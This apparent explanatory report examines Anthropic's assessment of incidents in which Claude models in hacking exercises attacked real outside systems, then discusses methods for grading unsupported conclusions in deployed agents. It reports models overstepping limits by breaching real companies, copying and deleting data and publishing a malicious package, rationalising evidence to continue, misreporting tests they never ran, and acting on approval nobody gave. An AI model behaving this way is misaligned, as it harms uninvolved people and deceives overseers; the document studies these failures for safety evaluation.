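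Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* on September 9, 2026. The assessment examines four incidents in which evidence from outside kept arriving for hours. All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

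- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising that the company was real.
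- **Claude Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, which had almost the same name. This happened in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, the model copied users' data and deleted an account.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It later entered an outside system and read one person's private information.

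Anthropic studied the first three in depth and found two faults. It calls one "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that help justify its actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

### The same evidence, alone and in context

To look for bias, the researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record, and asked the copy whether the result came from a real or simulated system. They compared these answers with what Mythos 5 had written about the same results during the incident. They did the same for the internal research model, using the evidence it had gathered while deciding whether its surroundings were real.

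| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy: sign of a real system | 79% | 66% |
| Original reasoning: sign of a real system | 1% | 31% |
| Original reasoning: sign of a simulation | 72% | 38% |
| Original reasoning: ambiguous | – | 24% |
| Original reasoning: took no position | 27% | 7% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the first covers a whole run and the second covers only a period of open deliberation. But in both cases the model could recognise signs of a real system that it interpreted differently during its task.

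Mythos 5 often treated signs that it was on the real internet as support for its view that it was in a simulation. After finding many genuine web addresses, it concluded that the simulation must be very elaborate. When outside security scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. If an ordinary-looking internet and a strange-looking one both count as signs of a simulation, no observation can lower the model's confidence, which violates the martingale rule.

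The comparison is weakened because the researchers asked the fresh copies a direct question, while the original model only volunteered its views. Mythos 5 took no position in 27% of cases, but this explains little of the gap, since it read fewer than 2% of the remaining results as real. A direct question during the incident might still have produced a different answer.

Anthropic tested this by pausing the record at many points and asking Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% well before publication and was near zero when the package went online, so the model's answers became less accurate even as evidence accumulated that real systems could be affected.

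After the software running the model replaced older parts of the record with a summary, the figure jumped back to about 40% and then settled near 30%. The model had not received better evidence, so the change suggests that its own accumulated text had been affecting its answers.

### When the evidence gets stronger

A biased reading would matter less if better evidence corrected it. The researchers tested whether it does by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript, often with one piece of evidence changed. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and edited the latest results to look more clearly real or more clearly simulated.

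| Edit to the record | Model says the target may be real | Model acts outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Stronger signs of a real system | 88% | about 45% |
| Stronger signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |

The stronger evidence changed the model's text but not its actions. In one replay, it wrote that the library looked like the real one "or a very complete simulation" and continued with what it was doing.

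A blunter edit did change the model's actions. The researchers added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, not an imitation. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The model's view of its surroundings therefore influenced its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

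That is far too high a bar for an action that could harm strangers. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 point, harming a real system costs L points, and the chance that the system is real is r. By the threshold rule from the beads game, going ahead is worthwhile only when

L < (1 − r) / r

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and the model answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. At 5%, proceeding is justified only if harming a real target would be less than 19 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good. At 1%, the limit rises to 99 times. The follow-up question contained no new evidence about the target, so the model had no grounds for the lower figure.

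This exchange was typical. When the model conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and said it was certainly in a simulation. It stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

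Mythos 5 may therefore not have been as sure as it sounded. Anthropic looked for more signs of this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a description of something real. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and the researchers treat these results as weak evidence.

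The model's recent actions had a clearer effect. In another set of replays, the researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of runs when this message came last, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also influenced how the model interpreted evidence.

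These replays can't show how a run would have gone with better evidence from the start. Each began with a record full of the model's earlier decisions, and the model may have kept following them partly because they were in the record. Other models also simulated some of the results and graded most of the replies.

Even an explicit statement may not always be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute found that the model continued its attack after learning that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

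### Three ways to reach the wrong conclusion

The three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth involved different mistakes, and not all of them were hasty.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken conclusion | The internet is simulated | The internet is simulated | I have permission |
| Effort to check | No systematic test | Long series of tests | Almost none |
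| Effect of stronger signs of a real system in replays | Changed its words but not its actions | Made stopping somewhat more likely | None, since it already thought the system was real |
| What reliably prevented the attack in replays | A plain statement that the machine was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real | A note from the operator forbidding access |

Mythos 5 jumped to the conclusion that it was in a simulation and then held on to it. Early on, it noticed that the software library looked like the real internet. At the next step, it wrote that publishing the package to the real library would be an attack and "NOT okay", but in the same passage it decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model's reasons included a date in 2026,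 which it took as proof that the scene was staged. The model never properly tested this conclusion afterwards, even though its plan depended on it.

The internal research model made the opposite kind of mistake at first. It wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether its surroundings were real and ran experiments to find out. Some evidence pointed to a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast to have crossed the internet. But most favoured a real system, and the model held that evidence to a stricter standard than the evidence for a simulation. The model searched thoroughly but weighed what it found unfairly, so this doesn't count as jumping to a conclusion. It reached the same wrong answer in 75% of replays, so the error wasn't a fluke.

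The model hadn't checked for this bias on its own, but it at least partly acknowledged the imbalance every time Anthropic asked about it. In 28% of its answers, it also switched to the conclusion that it was on the real internet.

It did jump to a second conclusion when it found other machines near its missing target. It quickly decided that they belonged to other competitors in the exercise, so it attacked them.

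When the researchers asked, Opus 4.7 correctly answered 89% of the time that the website belonged to a real company. But it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In 75% of its answers, it said it had permission, but when the researchers then asked who had granted that permission, it always answered that it had none. Without being asked, it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

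This is the clearest case of jumping to a conclusion. The missing evidence was a grant of permission, and one question was enough to reveal that nobody had given it. The model also wasn't confident in its conclusion. When asked to divide its belief among three explanations, it gave an average probability of 25% to the company having nothing to do with the exercise. At those odds, the attack would be worthwhile only if harming an outsider were less than three times as bad as finishing the exercise is good.

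The replays support this interpretation. Adding a record showing that the company was years old hardly changed how often Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate from 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access was read-only. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It treated the outside systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and never raised the question of whether it was allowed to enter them. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident, mainly because the model tried to abandon the task eight times.

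### How far the false prompt excuses the models

The models had good reason to start out believing they were in a simulation, because the people running the test had told them so. A player in the beads task likewise has good reason to trust the experimenter's description of the jars. Practice systems also commonly include realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so a convincing website is not clear evidence that the system is real.

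How much a realistic detail should count depends on how well a simulation could copy it. Suppose the prompt justifies 99% confidence in a simulation, and each new item is twice as likely on the real internet as in a practice system. Each item then halves the odds on a simulation. After seven independent items, confidence should be

99 / (99 + 2⁷) = 44%

If the practice system could copy every item perfectly, each would be equally likely either way and confidence should stay at 99%.

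The defence is therefore strongest for ordinary details, such as a realistic web page, and weaker for events that the designers of an exercise would have little reason to stage. Mythos 5 spent hundreds of steps trying to register accounts so that it could publish its package, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic considers such steps unlikely to be part of an exercise, and a test with one purpose would hardly need a working imitation of so much of the outside world.

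The defence also affects the comparison with fresh copies, because a copy that sees one web page without the prompt lacks the best reason to suspect a simulation. So 79% is not the correct reading of the evidence in context, and part of the gap between 79% and 1% may be justified. A better control would show the fresh copy the original prompt and one result, but none of the model's earlier reasoning or actions.

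The repeated questions to Mythos 5 come closer to this, because the prompt was the same throughout. A false prompt can explain why the model began by strongly believing it was in a simulation, but not why it acknowledged possible harm less and less often as signs of a real system accumulated.

Opus 4.7 has a different defence, which is that anything it could reach must have been part of the exercise if it really had no internet access. But the model itself described the website as real and live, which should have cast doubt on the statement that it had no internet access. Being able to reach the site was then no longer evidence of permission.

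The models also lacked a good way to quit an impossible task. When the researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending such a task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. If it had already started deliberating about the internet, it quit in only 40% of replays. Better instructions might have prevented the incident, even if the model read evidence no more fairly.

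### The first account and its revision

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. In Anthropic's account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated.

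In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It still blames the configuration error for exposing outside systems, but it now thinks the models' reasoning favoured a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. According to a list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had also given Congress the earlier explanation in a letter it later walked back.

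The July account described it as somewhat encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company. But when researchers restarted the model from that point and followed it for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop looks more like luck. The model might still have stopped eventually if each step gave it an independent chance to do so, but the researchers couldn't tell whether that was the case.

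Anthropic was assessing its own products, so an outside investigation would be more credible. The company has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. As of November 23, 2026, METR's list of updates included no report on the four incidents, though the list is incomplete.

METR has published related work. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, METR also reported on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed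 up its own development?* describes that work as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

### Newer models

Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in three ways. It restarted the Mythos 5 record from just before the decision to publish the package, with each model in control. It also ran new simulated exercises with no permitted solution. It then built 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and had a grader score each model from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

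| | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back on the next turn of the Mythos 5 record | 23% | 100% | about 85% |
| Took a severely harmful action in the simulated exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Average biased-reasoning score | about 4 | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |

The newer models did better on all three, but not in every situation. When the researchers restarted from the point in the internal research model's record where it turned to neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost always went ahead with that step.

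Whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the simulated exercises, it had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. This makes it hard to tell whether the model wrongly explained away evidence or noticed an unconvincing simulation. A lower rate of harm could also mean that a model acts more cautiously regardless of what it believes. Anthropic found some sign of this, since the newer models were less likely to cause severe harm even when they concluded that the situation was fake.

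Biased reasoning and harmful action don't always occur together either. Claude Opus 4.6 had a worse average score for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, but it took a severely harmful action in only 21% of the simulated exercises. So an evaluation of biased reasoning alone would not have identified Mythos 5 as the model most likely to cause harm.

### What training contributed

The researchers could not find a single cause in training. They searched records of reinforcement learning for cases where a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. These cases made up about 2–4% of training episodes in the five models they examined, and most were mild. The most common argument in the flagged cases from Mythos 5, appearing in 42% of them, was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

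In Mythos 5, this habit fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, and it stayed roughly level in three of the other models. If training had simply rewarded biased reasoning, the habit should have become more common, so these results are evidence against that explanation. However, the mild cases may have little to do with what happened in the incident.

In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions, such as paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, by saying that a website or application was simulated. This pattern is more specific and looks closer to the incident. The model was right that it was in a simulation, and many of its other training tasks were simulated too. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. That assumption would usually be correct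 in training but could be badly wrong elsewhere.

The clearest evidence about training concerns tasks that a model ought to give up. Anthropic prepared exercises with a legitimate obstacle that rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. The second version was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it despite slightly worse results on the company's alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

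Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a mid-training copy of Mythos 5 that had an average biased-reasoning score of about 5.2 and continued training it with a wider range of such exercises. The score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models were trained from the same copy, so this is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison between generations. But the experiment measured behaviour in simulated scenarios, and it didn't test separately whether the penalty for asking questions made the released model more willing to act on an assumption.

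## Detecting unwarranted conclusions in deployed systems

Anthropic's researchers could study a few transcripts at length because they already knew something had gone wrong in them. A company that runs a support chatbot or a coding agent has to find the unwarranted conclusions among thousands or millions of ordinary conversations, which is harder than running a benchmark.

Often nobody knows the right answer. If a coding agent blames a crash on a faulty memory chip and the user replaces the whole machine, nobody may ever learn the real cause. Users also want different things from the same request. An engineer who asks for a first guess about the crash will accept one, but a colleague about to order parts needs to know whether the agent checked its diagnosis.

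Serious cases are also rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds no fault can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to about 3,000 faults a day.

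### A procedure for reviewing transcripts

A reviewer can judge whether a conclusion was warranted without knowing whether it was right, as long as the transcript includes everything the model had seen. The tests in the earlier sections suggest this procedure:

1. Sort real transcripts by type of task and by how much harm a mistake could do, then sample at random within each group. Take a larger share of the high-stakes groups, and correct for this when estimating an overall rate.
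2. List each factual claim the model made and each consequential action it took, such as a refund, a deletion or a message to an outsider.
3. Beside each one, record what the model had seen by then, including user messages, documents and tool results. Leave out anything that arrived later.
4. Grade whether that evidence, together with reliable background knowledge, supports the claim as worded. For an action, also consider how bad a mistake would be.
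5. Have people grade a random subset without seeing the automatic grades. Include transcripts that the grader passed.
6. Replay selected cases with the evidence changed.
7. Follow outcomes where they become known, for example through reopened complaints or reversed code changes.

A review can miss incidents if it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It had overlooked a batch of runs that also had access, and the fourth incident was in that batch. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to find signs of internet access, such as public addresses. The filter passed 9.2 million transcripts to a model for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

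A filter like that works because internet access leaves recognisable traces, which unsupported conclusions usually don't. "The memory chip is faulty" reads the same whether or not the agent tested the chip, so a keyword search can't replace a random sample.

Unwarranted conclusions are sometimes easy to grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an early version of the model that wrote two computer opponents for a browser game and reported that the second had won decisively in its test runs. The model had run no tests, because it had no tool for running code in that conversation.

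### An invented support case

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that a coffee grinder hasn't arrived. The shop's agent opens the order and sees that the carrier marked the parcel as delivered on Tuesday. It could also open the driver's delivery photo, but instead it tells the customer that the driver left the parcel at the door and that someone must have taken it. It then closes the case as a theft, for which the shop gives no refund.

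| Claim or action | What the agent had seen | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier marked the parcel as delivered on Tuesday | The tracking entry | Supported |
| The driver left it at the customer's door | The tracking entry, which gives no location | Unsupported |
| Someone took it | The tracking entry and the customer's message | Unsupported |
| The agent closes the case without a refund | The same | Unsupported, and costly to the customer |

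The driver may have gone to the wrong house, given the parcel to a neighbour or scanned it too early. The agent jumped to a conclusion because it settled on theft without opening the photo, which would have taken a moment and could have helped to tell these possibilities apart. A reviewer would have had nothing to flag if the agent had called theft one possibility and then opened the photo.

Reviewers could test what the decision depended on by replaying the case with a photo of someone else's front door already in the record. They could also remove the tracking entry and compare the result with a control that removes something irrelevant, such as the customer's loyalty points. If the agent closes the case as a theft every time, it isn't relying on the tracking entry.

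If the customer's camera later shows a thief taking the parcel, the grade doesn't change, because the agent hadn't seen the footage. The shop can learn more by looking at many outcomes together. If 40 of every 100 parcels the agent called stolen turn up within a week, the agent is closing cases too readily, even if no single case proves it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A company with many transcripts will want a language model to do most of the grading. Suppose that 1% of transcripts contain an unwarranted conclusion. The grader catches 90% of these, but it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound transcripts. Out of 10,000 transcripts:

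- 100 contain the fault, and the grader flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are sound, and the grader flags 495 of them.

share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

About 85% of the flags are wrong, even though the grader judges most sound transcripts and most faulty ones correctly. Sound transcripts outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them leads to more false flags than there are correct ones.

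This is another reason to sort transcripts by stakes and task. In a group where 10% of transcripts contain the fault, two thirds of the same grader's flags would be right.

The share of transcripts that the grader flags is also a poor estimate of how common the fault is. Here it is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. A correction is possible if human checks have established how often the grader errs:

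true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If human reviewers had estimated that rate at 4% instead of 5%, the result would be 2.2%.

Missed cases are harder to find. The grader passes 9,415 transcripts, and only 10 of them contain the fault. Someone who rereads a random 500 of the passed transcripts will more likely than not find none of the 10, and may wrongly conclude that the grader misses nothing.

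### Graders that reason before they decide

If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 5% and the grader still caught 90% of the faults, nearly half of the flags would be right. A developer can lower the false-alarm rate by acting only on flags with a high score, but this usually means catching fewer faults. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured how many fewer faults are caught and whether reasoning first helps the grader.

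They had models decide whether a text was unsafe and, in a second task, whether the documents supplied with a question supported the answer. The second task is close to the grading step above. The table gives results for three models trained specially for these tasks, with and without a written chain of thought.

| | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, without | Faults caught at 1% false alarms, with reasoning | Faults caught, without |
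|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unsafe text | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Lynx-8B, unsupported answers | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, unsupported answers | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |

Reasoning improved accuracy in every row but reduced the number of faults caught under the strict limit. The loss was large for the first model and small for the last. If 1% of texts were unsafe, 29% of the first model's flags would be right without reasoning and 12% with it.

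The explanation resembles the fault these graders are supposed to find. One user asked for a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. At the start of its reasoning, the model gave this harmless request a 9% chance of being unsafe. It then wrote that the topic might attract people who are vulnerable to get-rich-quick schemes, and by the end its estimate was 99%. On average, the models' confidence in their false alarms rose as they reasoned. It ended up as high as their confidence in correct flags, so no confidence threshold could separate the two well.

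The rate of false alarms also varied widely between question sets. At its ordinary threshold, Lynx-8B with reasoning wrongly flagged 4% of the supported answers in a set about Covid and 45% in another called DROP. A developer therefore has to set the threshold using its own traffic, separately for each type of task.

The researchers had calculated the scores from the models' token probabilities. When they instead asked the models to state their confidence, they caught no faults under the strict limit on several sets of questions. Averaging over the two modes worked better than choosing one, and combining their scores kept most of the advantages of both.

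Chegini and colleagues reported the same figures in the conference version, published in March 2026. All the models were open and came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation or soon after, so a current grader may behave differently. Anyone using a current grader can repeat the comparison on a few hundred human-graded transcripts, although a limit as strict as 1% requires more transcripts.

### How far to trust a grader

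Two graders can disagree widely about the same answers, as they did about Gemini's accident reports, so it is worth measuring their agreement. But the percentage of transcripts on which they agree is misleading when faults are rare. Two graders who each flag a random 1% of transcripts will agree on 98% of them, because both pass nearly everything. A better measure is the percentage of the first grader's flagged transcripts that the second grader also flags, which is 1% for the random graders.

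Graders that agree can still be wrong, since models with similar training may share a blind spot. Graders may also be more lenient towards models from their own family. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling it that they came from Claude and sometimes that they came from another company's model. It was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told they came from Claude. This bias is small, and developers can avoid it by not telling the grader which model produced the transcript. A model's own account of its work can also mislead an automated reviewer, so graders should also judge the observations and actions without that account.

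A grader's standards can drift when a developer replaces the model behind it or rewrites its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier system cards, because the company's policies, graders and test data change over time. Published rates can also change much faster. Fortune reported that on the day OpenAI halved its published hallucination rate for Astra, it also cut the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra had a much lower rate than Sol before and after the change, but neither model's absolute rate was stable enough to rely on. One safeguard is to run every new version of the grader on a fixed set of transcripts that people have graded.

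Anthropic is most confident in results that compare a grader's output under different conditions, since these depend less on how strict the grader is. For example, suppose the invented grader with 5% false alarms is used on two models, one with the fault in 1% of its transcripts and the other in 2%. It flags 5.85% of the first model's transcripts and 6.70% of the second's. Both figures are far too high, but they rank the models correctly. They still understate the difference, since the second model's figure is only about 15% higher when its fault is twice as common.

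This comparison works only if the grader makes the same errors under both conditions. If one model writes longer or more persuasive replies, the grader may be more lenient with it, and the comparison will measure style as well as evidence. Replaying the same case with one fact changed reduces this problem, because nearly everything else stays the same.

### Replaying real traffic before release

A developer can also apply the grading to a model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call their method deployment simulation. They take recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common the known kinds will be. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check these estimates.

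They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories of misbehaviour ranged from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. When the real rate of a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

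For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a better forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

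The same graders produce the forecast and the figure used to check it, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders are right. A grader that misses half of all unsupported claims would miss half of them in replies from both before and after release.

Outside researchers don't have a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, a summary of the method, still recommends purpose-built tests for rare but severe failures.

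### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified about 99% or more of the records from six kinds of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

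Test results are harder to interpret when the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent decides that a customer database is fake and deletes it. If the database is fake and the agent had good evidence for this, its conclusion was warranted, and the test provides little information about what the agent would do with a real database that looked slightly odd. A good result can be equally hard to interpret, since the agent may have been careful only because it expected someone to grade it.

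The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI includes its findings in the system card. In simulated security exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes pointed to genuine flaws in the simulation. The institute notes that its results would be much weaker evidence about real use if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation. Its follow-up experiments on this question were still under way when OpenAI published the card.

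Good results had the same problem. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

Researchers can exclude the cases in which a model mentions being tested and check whether the result holds, but this misses cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

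### What laboratories measure

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model simulated the tools, and a monitor graded each result from 0 to 4 for the severity of its faults. OpenAI's examples of low-severity faults include overstating confidence and claiming more success than the work achieved.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
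| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 | 34 |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The first row also covers other minor faults, so it isn't a rate of overstated claims, but OpenAI reports that flags for concealed uncertainty were among those that fell. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested.

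The base-rate problem applies to the severe flags in particular. If the monitor wrongly flagged one sound task in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false alarms for each model, and only about 7 of Astra's flags and 46 of Sol's would be right. Astra would still show less severe behaviour than Sol, but nobody could tell from the raw counts how common that behaviour is or how much it had declined.

OpenAI also measures unsupported claims more directly. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it hadn't done. When a task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products normally include, so the ratios between the models are more informative than the absolute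 rates.

For factual errors, the company uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake. Astra made fewer errors on these than Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported mistake. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Users also report only the mistakes they notice, so the collection leaves out plausible guesses that nobody checks and unsupported answers that happen to be right.

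In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measures "motivated reasoning", which it defines as reaching conclusions that suit the task at hand and would change if the task were different. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions with each Claude model, and a judge model scored the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 showed less motivated reasoning than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and about as much as Claude Opus 5.

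These sessions were mostly simulated, although some started from records of real internal work. The judge scored every session for motivated reasoning, including those on subjects where it was unlikely to arise, so a low average may hide a serious problem in a few kinds of task. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. It lists very long tasks and impossible tasks among the audit's possible blind spots, and the security incidents involved both. Human checks of the scores would be especially useful because the judge was Mythos 5, whose biased reasoning had contributed to the worst incident.

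Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the models. It found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model acted on approval it didn't have, quoting words the user had never written. The monitoring looks for misconduct of this kind, so the rate doesn't measure how often the model draws unsupported conclusions in everyday answers.

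A third figure comes from a classifier that flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses claims that merely go beyond the evidence.

### Choosing a test

No single test covers all five forms of the fault, and each can give a reassuring or alarming result for the wrong reason.

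| Form of the fault | Test | Data needed | Main way the test misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated confidence | Compare stated confidence with accuracy, separately for full and incomplete evidence | Questions with known answers and a confidence figure for each reply | A good average hides overconfidence where evidence is thin |
| Answering without necessary information | Remove a necessary fact and count how often the model still answers | Matched complete and incomplete questions | A model that declines too often looks careful unless the complete questions count too |
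| Ending an investigation too early | Remove the grounds for a conclusion, and compare with a control that loses unrelated items | Full case files in which someone has marked the grounds | The remaining evidence may still support the conclusion |
| Settling on an answer before the reasoning supports it | Cut the chain of thought at several points and ask for the answer | The chain of thought, and a way to restart the model partway through | The model may have good reason to know the answer already |
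| Interpreting new evidence to fit an earlier conclusion | Compare how the model reads each item in context and alone, then replay the case with stronger evidence | Complete transcripts with tool results, and a way to rerun the model | The context may justify a different reading |
| Any of these in real use | Sample transcripts and grade each claim and action against what the model had seen | Real transcripts with tool results, and a subset that people have graded | When the fault is rare, most flags may be false alarms |

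## Whether the problem matters for safety

A model that jumps to conclusions is unreliable, but it takes a further argument to show that it is unsafe. That argument has four premises:

1. Models draw unwarranted conclusions in situations that arise in ordinary use.
2. People act on these conclusions, or the models act on them as agents.
3. The resulting harm is sometimes serious or hard to reverse.
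4. Greater capability does not by itself remove the fault.

The problem matters for safety only if all four conditions hold. For example, a guess does no harm if nobody acts on it, and a fault that the next model won't have deserves little effort today.

The first premise has the most direct support. The models that Handler and colleagues tested answered about 30% of health conversations too early, and Claude models intruded on real companies' systems after assuming the systems were part of an exercise. The other premises depend on what happens after a model reaches its conclusion.

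### People who rely on a model's answer

People could protect themselves from a model's guesses by treating them as guesses. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether they do. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

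In the first experiment, participants without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved wrong answers, and the gap grew.

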